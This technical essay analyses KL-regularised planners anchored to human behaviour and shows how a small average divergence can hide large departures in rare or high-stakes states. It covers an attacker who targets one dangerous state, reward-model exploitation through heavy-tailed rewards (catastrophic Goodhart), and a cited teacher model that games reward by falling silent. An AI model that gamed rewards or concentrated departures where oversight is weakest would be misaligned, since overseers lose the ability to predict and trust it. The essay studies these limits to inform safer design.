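# Human-regularised planners and their departures from human behaviour in rare, high-stakes or unfamiliar states

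## What is a human-regularised planner, and why would an overseer want one?

A human-regularised planner is a computer system that chooses actions by weighing their expected consequences against a penalty for departing from a model of what people would do. Researchers have built such planners for board games and simulated driving, and developers train language models on a closely related objective. The approach combines two older methods, planning and the imitation of recorded human choices. Planning here means estimating the future value of actions through search, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), or both. Planning alone often produces strong behaviour that people find hard to follow, while imitation alone produces familiar behaviour but usually performs worse than the people it imitates. A planner that combines the two should be capable and also easier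 to anticipate, which matters most to its overseers, the people who have to approve, correct or stop it.

### States, values and the human model

A state is the situation in which the planner must choose, such as a chess position or a traffic scene. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Planners seldom have the true Q, so they use an estimate, and any error in it affects their choice of action.

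Engineers build the human model by behavioural cloning, the standard form of imitation learning. They collect records of states and the actions people took in them, then train a neural network to maximise the probability it gives those actions. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a current example, Maia-3, which learns from fast games on the online platform Lichess to predict a player's move from the position and the two players' ratings. For driving, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, fit a network to driving logs in the same way and freeze it before the planner begins to learn. A network in this role is called the anchor, written τ, and like any model, it describes human behaviour incompletely and with errors.

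The usual measure of how far a policy lies from the anchor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a single state it is

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/τ(a)),

where the sum runs over the available actions. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the planner's own choices as the weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that a car can stay in its lane or overtake, and that the anchor gives these actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A planner that chooses between them by a fair coin has a divergence of 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. One that always overtakes has ln(1/0.1), about 2.3 nats, and one that copies the anchor has zero. The order of the two policies matters: for the coin-tossing planner, KL(τ‖π) is only 0.37 nats.

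### The piKL objective

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, turned this measure into a price. In their algorithm, piKL, each player maximises expected value minus a charge for divergence. For one state with fixed action values, the objective is

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π‖τ).

The penalty weight λ is the price, in units of value, of one nat of divergence. The policy that maximises the objective has a simple form:

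π(a) = τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

If we write π\* for the policy in the formula, taking logarithms gives Q(a) = λ·ln(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ·ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, so maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π\*), which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same equivalence for language models and treats the anchor as a prior belief about what to do and exp(Q/λ) as the evidence that revises it.

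If overtaking in the car example is worth one unit more than staying in lane, the planner overtakes 11% of the time at λ = 10, barely more than the anchor. It overtakes 23% of the time at λ = 1 and 94% at λ = 0.2. A very large λ therefore reproduces the anchor, while a very small one gives almost all the probability to the action with the highest estimated value, however rarely people take it. The planner never takes an action to which the anchor assigns zero probability. Its departure from the anchor depends on the gap in value divided by λ, so a λ that keeps it close to the anchor when stakes are low can let it move far away when they are high. Similarly, Jacob and colleagues prove that as the algorithm keeps running, the divergence ends up no greater than D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the player's possible rewards.

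In a game with several players, the value of a move is not fixed because it depends on what the others do. The version of piKL for simultaneous moves therefore runs over many rounds. In each round, every player samples an action, updates a running average of what each of its actions would have earned, and resets its policy to a compromise between those averages and the anchor. Over many rounds, the update rule approaches the formula above, with the running averages in place of Q. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* by drawing λ from a range of values, and used it to train an agent for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and conquest.

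A penalty of this sort is one of two ways to hold a planner near its anchor. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) describes both: a soft penalty with a constant λ, or a constraint with a bound ε. A constant λ doesn't fix how much the planner diverges, whereas a constraint caps the divergence and lets the penalty's weight take whatever value keeps the planner within the cap. The designer of a constraint must also decide what the bound covers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, analyse a limit on divergence over an agent's whole lifetime. For a system that acts step by step, this lifetime divergence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A limit on average divergence, over states or over an episode, sets no separate limit for any single state. Penalties usually apply to averages too. Cornelisse and colleagues, for instance,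 penalise the mean divergence over the states that their driving policy visits.

### Tree search as an implicit penalty

Some planners have an anchor without any KL term in their code. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, simulates many continuations from the current state. At each step of a simulation it follows the action with the highest score

Q(a) + c·τ(a)·√N / (1 + n(a)),

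where N counts the simulations through that state so far, n(a) counts those that tried action a, and c is a constant. The second term draws the search towards actions that a learned policy, the prior, favours, and it fades as the search tries them. The program then acts according to how often it visited each action.

In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill and colleagues (2020) proved that these visit frequencies track the policy τ that maximises expected value minus λ·KL(τ‖π), where π is the prior. AlphaZero learns this prior from its own games. Jacob and colleagues replaced it with a policy trained on human play, so the penalty applies to departures from that human policy.

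Tree search matches piKL only approximately. In tree search, λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a designer who allows more thinking time also weakens the influence of the human model, perhaps without meaning to. Tree search also uses KL(τ‖π) where piKL uses KL(π‖τ). KL(τ‖π) penalises a planner heavily for dropping an action that people take, but lightly for adding one that they do not. If a planner moves half its probability onto an action to which the anchor gives one chance in a million, the penalty is about 0.7 nats under KL(τ‖π) and about 6.2 under KL(π‖τ). Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical for playing strength or for predicting typical moves, but the difference is hard to dismiss for an overseer who worries about rare actions.

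### The case for human-like planning

A planner can learn without human data through self-play, in which it trains against copies of itself. This works well in two-player games of pure conflict, where a fully converged strategy holds up against any opponent. But when players also have to coordinate, there may be several stable ways to behave, and a convention is a group's choice among them, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. Simulated cars may learn never to hit one another, yet all drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they will join. More computing power does not solve this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that an agent that learned a cooperative game from scratch, with a free channel for messages, would almost certainly not learn to communicate in English.

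Designers can try to write the conventions into the reward, but they have to think of each one. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned reward terms in GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play driving system. An anchor instead gets the conventions from records of people who already follow them.

The argument so far concerns people who share the road or the board with the planner. An overseer also needs to forecast what the planner will do, and anyone who has lived among people can make a forecast by asking what a sensible person would do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) gives some evidence that people forecast machines this way too. When its subjects forecast a language model's economic choices, they leaned towards what people choose and what they themselves would choose, and they forecast other people more accurately than the model. The study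 concerns single economic decisions, not long sequences of actions, so it supports the argument only indirectly. If overseers expect human behaviour by default, a planner that mostly acts like a person will usually match their forecasts, but this will also confirm a habit that gives them no warning of when the planner will act differently.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI alignment, makes the related point that the less human-like an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a given case. But he denies that safe behaviour has to be human-like. In his view, an AI with quite alien motives could be safe if it reliably rejected the dangerous options it actually encountered. Human-likeness therefore helps an overseer forecast behaviour but doesn't guarantee safety, since people also do dangerous things in predictable ways.

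### Anchor, people and overseer

Calling a planner "human-like" can mean that it is close to the anchor, close to real people, or predictable to an overseer, and a planner can have some of these properties without the others.

Closeness to the anchor is what the penalty acts on. Engineers can compute it in any state, because they hold both probability distributions.

Closeness to real people is harder to establish than closeness to the anchor, and does not follow from it. Suppose that people never take a certain action, that the anchor gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and that the planner copies the anchor exactly. The planner's divergence from the anchor is zero, and the divergence of people from the anchor is only about 0.001 nats, so the anchor looks like an excellent fit. Yet the planner's divergence from people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action that they never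 take. Cohen and colleagues state the general result that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences from a common anchor put no limit on the divergence between the planner and people. Fitting an anchor to data can at best make the divergence of people from the anchor small, which is the wrong direction for the guarantee an overseer would want. Researchers therefore also test planners directly against human records. The standard test in chess is move-matching accuracy, which *Chessformer* defines as the rate at which a model correctly predicts the move a person played in a position from a real game. This measure is an average, and it covers only positions that people reached.

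Predictability depends on the overseer as well as on the planner. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on robots that plan around human observers, distinguishes the model a person uses to plan her own behaviour from her mental model of the robot, which sets her expectations of it. A robot with a protruding arm may take a detour to keep the arm off a wall, and an observer who does not have the arm in mind will find the detour odd, even if she would make the same detour while carrying a ladder. Conversely, a machine that brakes at a fixed distance from every obstacle is very easy to predict, even though it is unlike any human driver. People also vary. If half of all drivers would go and half would wait, a planner could match them perfectly and its overseer still would not know which it would do.

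### Critical states and sparse states

At most moments in most tasks, the choice of action matters little. On an empty highway it hardly matters whether a car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to the left, but it matters a great deal if the vehicle ahead slams on its brakes. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call the second situation a critical state, one in which the values of the available actions differ greatly. Formally, a state is critical when the best action's Q exceeds the average Q over all actions by more than some threshold. They also warn that a passenger cannot tell from a summary statistic, such as a million miles driven without an accident, which states a car handles badly.

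A sparse state is one with little or no human data near it, so the anchor must extrapolate. Sparseness depends on the available data, not on the stakes. A state can be sparse because the situation is new to everyone, or because of an ordinary decision about which data to include. For example, the training set for Maia-3 leaves out moves made under time pressure, so the model has no direct data on how people choose with seconds left on the clock. A state can be both critical and sparse, as many emergencies are.

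The failure takes a different form in critical and sparse states. When all actions have equal value, the piKL formula returns the anchor exactly, so a planner on a quiet road will look as human as its anchor does. In a critical state, the gain from an unusual action can outweigh the divergence penalty, and the planner may swerve onto the shoulder where nearly every driver would brake. Such moments are too rare to change the average much. In a sparse state, the anchor has too little data to rule out actions that no person would take, so the planner can take one with little penalty and may not need to stray from the anchor at all. An engineer who logged KL(π‖τ) state by state would see a spike at the swerve, but the log could stay close to zero in the sparse state.

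## How can a small average divergence hide a large departure?

The average divergence of a planner from its anchor is a weighted sum over states:

average divergence = Σ d(s) · KL(π(·|s)‖τ(·|s)),

where d(s) is the share of decisions that arise in state s, and the KL term is the local divergence in that state. Each local divergence counts only in proportion to how often its state comes up, so a rare state can have a very large one and barely move the total.

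### Averaging over rare states

Suppose a state arises once in 10,000 decisions. People choose a certain action there 1% of the time, the anchor models them correctly, and the planner always chooses that action. The local divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which adds only 4.6/10,000, or 0.00046 nats, to the average. If the designer limits the average to 0.05 nats, the planner has used less than 1% of that limit. It could do the same in 108 such states and stay within the limit, provided it copied the anchor everywhere else.

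Making the action rarer among people changes the result little. If people chose it one time in a million, the local divergence would be 13.8 nats and its contribution to the average 0.0014 nats, still under 3% of the budget. The local divergence grows only with the logarithm of the action's rarity, and it is then weighted by how often the state occurs.

The rate at which a planner matches human moves is no more sensitive to such a departure than the average divergence is. In the example state, at most 99% of people make any other single choice, so a planner that switches from that choice to the unusual one loses at most 98 percentage points of accuracy there and 0.0098 points over all decisions. Jacob and colleagues report chess and Go accuracies with standard errors of about 0.1 points, ten times as large.

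The average divergence alone cannot determine how large the largest local divergence is. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that no function of the total divergence between two versions of a language model over a response can bound the largest local divergence. In their counterexample, one context has probability p and a local divergence of 1 nat, and the divergence is zero in all other contexts. The total is then p, which goes to zero as the context becomes rarer, while the largest local divergence stays at 1 nat.

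Averages came into use for practical reasons. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) studied a learner that improves its policy in small steps, with its previous policy as the anchor. Their theory called for a limit on divergence in every state. They judged this impractical because it creates too many constraints, so they limited the average divergence instead, which they described as a heuristic. The two limits performed about equally well in their experiments, but performance meant average reward, so the result gives little reassurance to an overseer worried about one bad state.

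### From steps to episodes

An overseer usually cares about a whole episode, such as a game, a car journey or a conversation. The probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability of each action, which comes from the policy, and the probability of each resulting state, which comes from the environment. The environment's factors are the same for the planner and the anchor, so they cancel in the ratio of the two episode probabilities. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. Averaging over the planner's own episodes then gives the chain rule, of which the earlier sum for an agent's lifetime is one case:

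KL(P_π‖P_τ) = E_π[ Σ KL(π(·|s_t)‖τ(·|s_t)) ],

where P_π and P_τ are the distributions over whole episodes and the sum runs over the steps t.

A per-step figure can therefore seem much stricter than it is. A mean of 0.05 nats per decision adds up to 5 nats over 100 decisions, which is enough to guarantee an event that would happen in one human episode in 148. Over 1,000 decisions it adds up to 50 nats, enough to guarantee an event with a human probability of about 2 in 10²².

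The mean divergence per step also falls when an episode gets longer, even if the departure in it stays the same. One departure of 4.6 nats averages 0.23 nats per decision over 20 decisions, and 0.0046 over 1,000. Cohen and colleagues observed a similar effect in a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. They fixed the model's total divergence budget for the conversation at 10 or 20 nats. The model used much of it early to switch to saying nothing, after which staying silent added very little divergence. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the total budget, empty replies became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10, although the divergence per token (a word or piece of a word) had fallen. They advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

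Even the total leaves out timing, which matters because an early departure changes the situation in which the planner makes every later choice. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) bound the error caused when a language model in training departs from the slightly older copy that generated its training text. In their bound, the weight of a departure is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a departure at the first token has 999 times the weight of one at the next-to-last.

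Li and colleagues show how quickly guarantees based on a small divergence per token weaken as a response gets longer. For a response of 4,096 tokens with at most 0.0001 nats of divergence at each token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 in the predicted gain from an update, even though the reward cannot exceed 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with a second measure of divergence, but these are still too loose to guarantee anything in this example.

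Small departures can also add up to a bad outcome even when no single action is striking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes. A policy trained partly to save money on insulin gave slightly less of it than the base policy it was anchored to. Their choices stayed close, but the simulated patients' typical glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range.

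The same paper proves that for any penalty on the average divergence between action choices, there is an environment in which a policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised objective but lower on the true one. The proof relies on a policy that doubles a small probability. Suppose, for example, that the base policy leaves a safe state with a probability of 1% per step, and the planner with 2%. The divergence at each step in that state is only 0.004 nats. After 100 steps, however, the probability of having left the safe state is 87% for the planner and 63% for the base policy.

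### How far can one event rise?

An episode budget does put a ceiling on every event. Let q be the probability of some event under the anchor and p its probability under the planner. The event can be anything that either happens in an episode or does not, such as a collision. Reducing an episode to a yes or no throws information away, and throwing information away can never increase KL divergence. This is the data-processing inequality. If the divergence over the whole episode is at most B, it follows that

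p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ B.

When p is small but far above q, the left side is roughly p·ln(p/q). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same approximation for the divergence that results from making a rare output more common. With a limit of 0.1 nats per episode, the planner can raise the probability of an event from the human level of one in a million to about 1.2%, making it roughly 12,000 times as likely. The table gives the highest probability the planner can reach under other limits.

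| Probability under the anchor | 0.01 nats per episode | 0.1 nats | 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.8% | 3.7% | 22% |
| One in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| One in a billion | 0.08% | 0.7% | 5.9% |

A planner at the ceiling would behave like the anchor in nearly all episodes. In the remaining 1.2%, it would behave as the anchor does in the very rare episodes where the event occurs. Whether it can reach the ceiling depends on how much its actions can change the event's probability. It cannot change the odds of a lightning strike, for example.

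From the top of the table to the bottom, q falls by a factor of a million, but the ceiling falls by a factor of no more than about ten. In an extreme case, Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would score highly with a reward model, a network that grades a language model's answers. The best text they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the base model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026, so the penalty would easily deter a planner from doing so. A hard budget of 0.1 nats would still allow that text in about one episode in 13,000. Such a budget completely rules out an event only if the anchor gives it a probability of exactly zero.

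### Which states, and which direction?

The chain rule and the event bound both assume that the average runs over the states the planner visits, and that the planner's own choices supply the weights. Neither assumption always holds. Cornelisse and colleagues apply their penalty over the states that their driving policy visits, and contrast this with averaging over the human records. Schulman and colleagues average over the states that the previous policy visited.

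If a designer averages the divergence over human records, states that people never reach have a weight of zero, so the planner can do anything in them without raising the average. For example, suppose a junction accounts for one in 10,000 recorded decisions, and the anchor gives a probability of one in a thousand to turning onto a closed service road there. A planner that always makes that turn adds 6.9/10,000, or about 0.0007 nats, to the average. Its next several hundred decisions add nothing, because no human record covers what it does on the service road.

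An average over the planner's own visits would count each of those decisions. It would also give more weight to a state that people seldom enter if the planner sought it out. In the first example, if the planner steered into the critical state often enough to make it one decision in a hundred, that state's contribution would rise from 0.00046 to 0.046 nats and use up most of the budget. Averaging this way helps only to the extent that the anchor accurately predicts what people would do in such states.

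The direction of the divergence matters at least as much. Suppose people never take a certain action, the anchor gives it zero probability, and the planner takes it 10% of the time and otherwise copies the anchor. KL(π‖τ) is infinite because it contains the term 0.1·ln(0.1/0). KL(τ‖π) weights each action by its probability under the anchor, so the new action contributes nothing directly. The divergence is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, which comes from the planner making every other action 10% less likely.

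Under a budget of B on KL(τ‖π) over whole episodes, an event that never happens under the anchor can reach a probability of 1 − e^(−B), which is 9.5% for 0.1 nats. Real anchors are neural networks and seldom output an exact zero, so the difference between the two directions of KL is usually smaller, as it was for the one-in-a-million action in the comparison of piKL with tree search.

Designers choose which policy's actions weight the log-ratio and which policy's states to average over, and the combined effect is easy to overlook. Schulman and colleagues use the old policy for both, which is the lenient option each time. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes a limit that weights by the new policy's actions but still averages over the old policy's states. A new action in a familiar state then counts heavily towards the limit, but whatever the planner goes on to do in an unfamiliar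 state does not count. This may do little harm when the anchor is the planner's own recent policy, because the two visit much the same states. When the anchor is a fixed human policy, the planner can keep drifting away from it throughout training.

### Localised danger and a reply

One proposal for introducing AI systems gradually is to keep each new policy within a small KL distance of a policy already known to be safe. An informal objection is that this limit may stop an attacker who changes the policy at random but not one who optimises the changes. Every safe policy may have a dangerous one close by, because a small part of a policy can make it dangerous.

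Suppose there are 10,000 equally common states, one of them dangerous, and the average divergence is limited to 0.05 nats. If a complete departure from human behaviour in one state has a divergence of 4.6 nats, an attacker who picks states at random can depart completely in 108 of them, with about a 1% chance of including the dangerous one. An attacker who knows which state is dangerous can depart only there, using under 1% of the total divergence allowed. A planner can do the same without being malicious if it estimates more value in that state than elsewhere.

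Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards. If the anchor's rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the anchor. Suppose the reward under the anchor exceeds x with probability 1/x². It then exceeds one million once in 10¹² episodes. A policy that raises this frequency to once in 100,000 episodes can increase the average reward by at least 10 units with a divergence of less than 0.00016 nats.

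When those extreme rewards are errors in the reward function, the planner can collect them without being any more useful than the base model. If the rewards are light-tailed instead, a small divergence guarantees a small change in average reward. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed, so the extreme version of the argument may not apply to language models trained on similar rewards. They also note that the low-divergence policies in their theorem are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may well produce others.

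The best reply to the objection is that limiting the average divergence does limit how often bad events happen. Cohen and colleagues argue in favour of KL(π‖τ) that outcomes that are very unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely. The average is also a reasonable thing to control for expected reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* shows that limiting average divergence bounds how much performance an update can lose in the worst case. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives one bound from the largest divergence and another from the average divergence summed over a response, and finds the second tighter for long responses.

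Limiting the average divergence is enough when harms are small and add up. Suppose a human driver dents a bumper on one trip in a million and the divergence budget is 0.1 nats per trip. The planner can then dent bumpers on at most 1.2% of trips. At $500 a dent, that is about $6 a trip, which an operator can weigh against the planner's benefits.

The reply fails when a single event does unacceptable harm. If the event is a fatal crash, people have a 1% chance of at least one in 10,000 trips, while a planner at its ceiling would have more than a 99% chance within 400 trips. The guarantees on expected performance don't help here, because they become weaker as the possible catastrophe becomes worse. The bound of Schulman and colleagues multiplies the divergence by the largest advantage that any action can have over the policy's average, and the bound of Mao and colleagues multiplies it by the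 largest possible reward.

A designer could instead apply the 0.1-nat limit to all 10,000 trips together. The chance of at least one fatal crash could then rise from 1% to at most about 8%. But the planner could diverge by an average of only 0.00001 nats per trip, so it could hardly drive any better than the people it imitates.

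## Do departures gather in high-stakes states?

A limit on average divergence allows a large departure in a rare state, but it allows the same departure elsewhere. Where a planner diverges depends on what it gains by diverging. For a planner that optimises the penalised objective exactly, the piKL formula gives this relationship, with π(a) proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

### How divergence grows with the value gap

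Taking the logarithm of the formula and averaging over the planner's choices gives the local divergence exactly:

KL(π‖τ) = E_π[Q]/λ − ln Z, with Z = E_τ[exp(Q/λ)].

Adding a constant to every Q changes nothing, so let the anchor's average value be zero. If the values differ by much less than λ, exp(Q/λ) is close to 1 + Q/λ + Q²/(2λ²). Averaged over the anchor's choices, this makes ln Z about Var_τ(Q)/(2λ²). The planner's probabilities are then close to τ(a)·(1 + Q(a)/λ), so E_π[Q] is about Var_τ(Q)/λ and the first term is about Var_τ(Q)/λ². Subtracting the second term leaves

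KL(π‖τ) ≈ Var_τ(Q)/(2λ²),

where Var_τ(Q) is the variance of the action values, weighted by how often the anchor takes each action. Doubling every value difference in a state therefore roughly quadruples the divergence there.

Suppose people choose the better of two actions 5% of the time, the anchor models them correctly, and λ is 0.1. The table gives the exact results.

| Value gap | Planner's probability of the rarer action | Local divergence (nats) |
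|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5% | 0.00025 |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 0.043 |
| 0.29 | 50% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 3.0 |

When the gap is 0.01, an observer could not tell the planner from a person. When the gap is 100 times as large, the planner almost always takes the action that people rarely take, and its divergence from human behaviour is about 12,000 times as large. The planner is equally likely to take either action when the gap is λ·ln(0.95/0.05) = λ·ln 19, or about 0.29.

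An action's rarity among people does little to stop the planner from taking it, because the gap required grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. For an action that people take one time in a million, the odds become even at a gap of 1.38, less than five times as large. The variance formula misses this because it weights each action by its human probability. If such an action is better by 2, the formula predicts a divergence of 0.0002 nats, but the true divergence is 13.8 nats and the planner takes the action 99.8% of the time.

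High stakes, however, lead to large departures only when the planner assigns the highest value to an action that people seldom take. If the action people usually choose is better by 1, the planner almost always chooses it too, and the divergence is only 0.05 nats. For example, most drivers brake when the car ahead stops, and a planner that assigns the highest value to braking will also brake.

### A ceiling that rises with the stakes

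The ceiling of D/λ on piKL's divergence, mentioned earlier, has the same dependence on stakes. It comes from Theorem 1 of Jacob and colleagues, which bounds the divergence of a player's average policy after T rounds by

(R/T + D)/λ.

Here R is the player's regret, the amount by which the best fixed policy in hindsight would have outscored it, penalties included, and D is again the bound on rewards. The proof uses the fact that the anchor is itself a fixed policy and incurs no penalty. As R/T shrinks to zero, the player does at least as well as if it had copied the anchor. Its penalty, λ times the divergence, therefore can't exceed the extra reward it gains, which is at most D.

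The ceiling of D/λ is often too high to constrain the planner. Scores in Diplomacy lie between 0 and 1, and Jacob and colleagues ran their agent with values of λ that included 0.1 and 0.001. These values give ceilings of 10 and 1,000 nats per turn, while 13.8 nats are enough to make a one-in-a-million action certain. To lower the ceiling to 0.05 nats when D is 1, a designer would need a λ of 20. That planner would hardly be planning, since it would choose the better action only 5.2% of the time in the two-action example with a gap of 1.

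### One price for every state

A designer might hope that a cap on average divergence would make the planner spread its departures thinly. The opposite happens. To maximise average value under such a cap, the standard method is to put a price λ on divergence and maximise

Σ d(s) · [E_π[Q(s, a)] − λ·KL(π(·|s)‖τ(·|s))].

A single cap covers divergence in all states, so the penalty per unit of divergence, λ, is the same in each, and the planner solves the piKL problem in every state with that λ. If a little more divergence added more value in one state than in another, the planner could gain by shifting some divergence there, and it would continue until the marginal gains were equal. When actions also affect which states come later, Q has to include the expected penalties in those states, but λ is still the same in every state.

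Suppose that the two actions above have a gap of 0.01 in 9,999 of 10,000 decisions and a gap of 1 in the remaining one. At λ = 0.1 the average divergence is 0.00055 nats, and the one critical decision accounts for 54% of it and for about two thirds of the planner's gain in value over the anchor. A planner that had to diverge from the anchor by exactly 0.00055 nats in every state would choose the rarer action about 5.7% of the time and gain about half as much.

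The frequency d(s) multiplies both the value and the penalty, so it has no effect on the best policy in a state. If the critical decision came up once in a million times instead of once in 10,000, the planner would still take the unusual action 99.9% of the time at the same λ, but the state's contribution to the average divergence would fall from 0.0003 nats to 0.000003. A departure caused by high stakes is therefore harder to see in the average when the state is rare. Under a fixed divergence budget, rarity also makes the departure slightly larger, because a rarer state uses less of the budget and λ can then be lower.

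The penalty for departing from human behaviour also usually has the same weight in every state. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers of language models regularise with a KL penalty that has one coefficient, as of 2026. Bakhtin and colleagues draw λ from a distribution when modelling the players in Diplomacy, but that distribution does not depend on the stakes of the position, and their agent chooses its own moves with a low λ. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes an exception, a method for choosing among a language model's candidate answers. It estimates how the highest scores are distributed for each prompt and adjusts how cautiously it chooses accordingly.

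### Rewards with heavy tails

The effect of high stakes has no limit if rewards are unbounded. When rewards under the anchor have a heavy tail, Z is infinite for every λ, and the penalised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues call the resulting failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

When the anchor's reward has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average reward with a tiny divergence from the anchor. The proof constructs such a policy from a high threshold t, which the anchor's reward exceeds with probability q. The policy raises that probability to c/t, where c can be any number, by scaling up the probabilities of all outcomes above the threshold equally and scaling the rest down to compensate. Each outcome above the threshold has a reward greater than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more.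 The divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/q). Because the tail is heavy, q shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, so ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t and the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the anchor exceeds a threshold t with probability q = exp(−√t), and let the gain c be 10. At a threshold of one million, q is e^(−1000), yet the gain requires a KL divergence from the anchor of only 0.01 nats. At a threshold of 100 million, it requires 0.001 nats. If q is exp(−t) instead, the tail is light and the same gain requires about 10 nats at either threshold. With a normal distribution, the required divergence rises with the threshold.

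The proof carries over to language models because a model builds its text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some policy for choosing tokens. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for rewards that are the sum of true usefulness and an error. If usefulness and error are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises usefulness without limit. But they doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness.

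To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and gave the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, another 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the smaller model and for Starling on the written texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. These samples are too small to show how scores are distributed among one-in-a-billion texts, so they also searched directly for high-scoring text, with the meagre results already described.

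Later work has mostly studied best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grows, the choice depends increasingly on extreme scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) models the score as true quality, which is bounded, plus an independent error. As N grows, the quality of the chosen answer approaches the maximum if the errors are normally distributed, levels off below the maximum if their tail is exactly exponential, and eventually falls back to the average of all answers if the tail is heavier.

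Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare on real data, and in their tests on public data all of them were in code generation. They produced another by hiding the questions from a reward model judging mathematics answers. The share of correct choices peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256. Their analysis also shows that any such test is limited, because N candidates probe only about the top 1/N of the scores. A test at N = 256 would miss a fault in the top millionth.

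Even when score errors have light tails, selecting the highest-scoring candidate can fail if the errors depend on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers normally distributed scores that are higher on average for correct answers but more spread out for wrong ones. As the number of candidates grows, selection helps at first, but then wrong answers start to get the highest scores. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly 3,000 candidates. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, this happens at about 7 candidates.

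In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine whether KL-penalised training runs into the same trouble. They agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tail heavier by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the modified reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger, separate reward model first rose and then collapsed. In a second experiment, they left the reward unchanged and trained a model to attack it by searching for token sequences with abnormally high scores. The rewards became heavy-tailed during training, and the separate score again rose and then fell. A reward model that looks safe on ordinary text can therefore be unsafe once a planner optimises against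 it.

The unlimited version of the argument therefore remains possible, but it has not been shown to hold for ordinary reward models. The two-action example doesn't depend on it, since a finite gap of a few times λ is enough.

### Learned policies, search and wrong values

The formula describes the best policy for the objective, but training may not find that policy. How often a state arises cancels out when one solves for the optimum, but it still determines how much experience a network gets in that state. A state that arises once in 10,000 decisions supplies 100 of every million training decisions. In those 100, a policy that starts as a copy of the anchor would try the 5% action about five times and would almost certainly never try a one-in-a-million action. Such a network may stay much closer to the anchor in rare states than the formula predicts. It may also carry over a habit from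 more common states that resemble them, in which case the stakes in the rare state have little effect on what the network does there.

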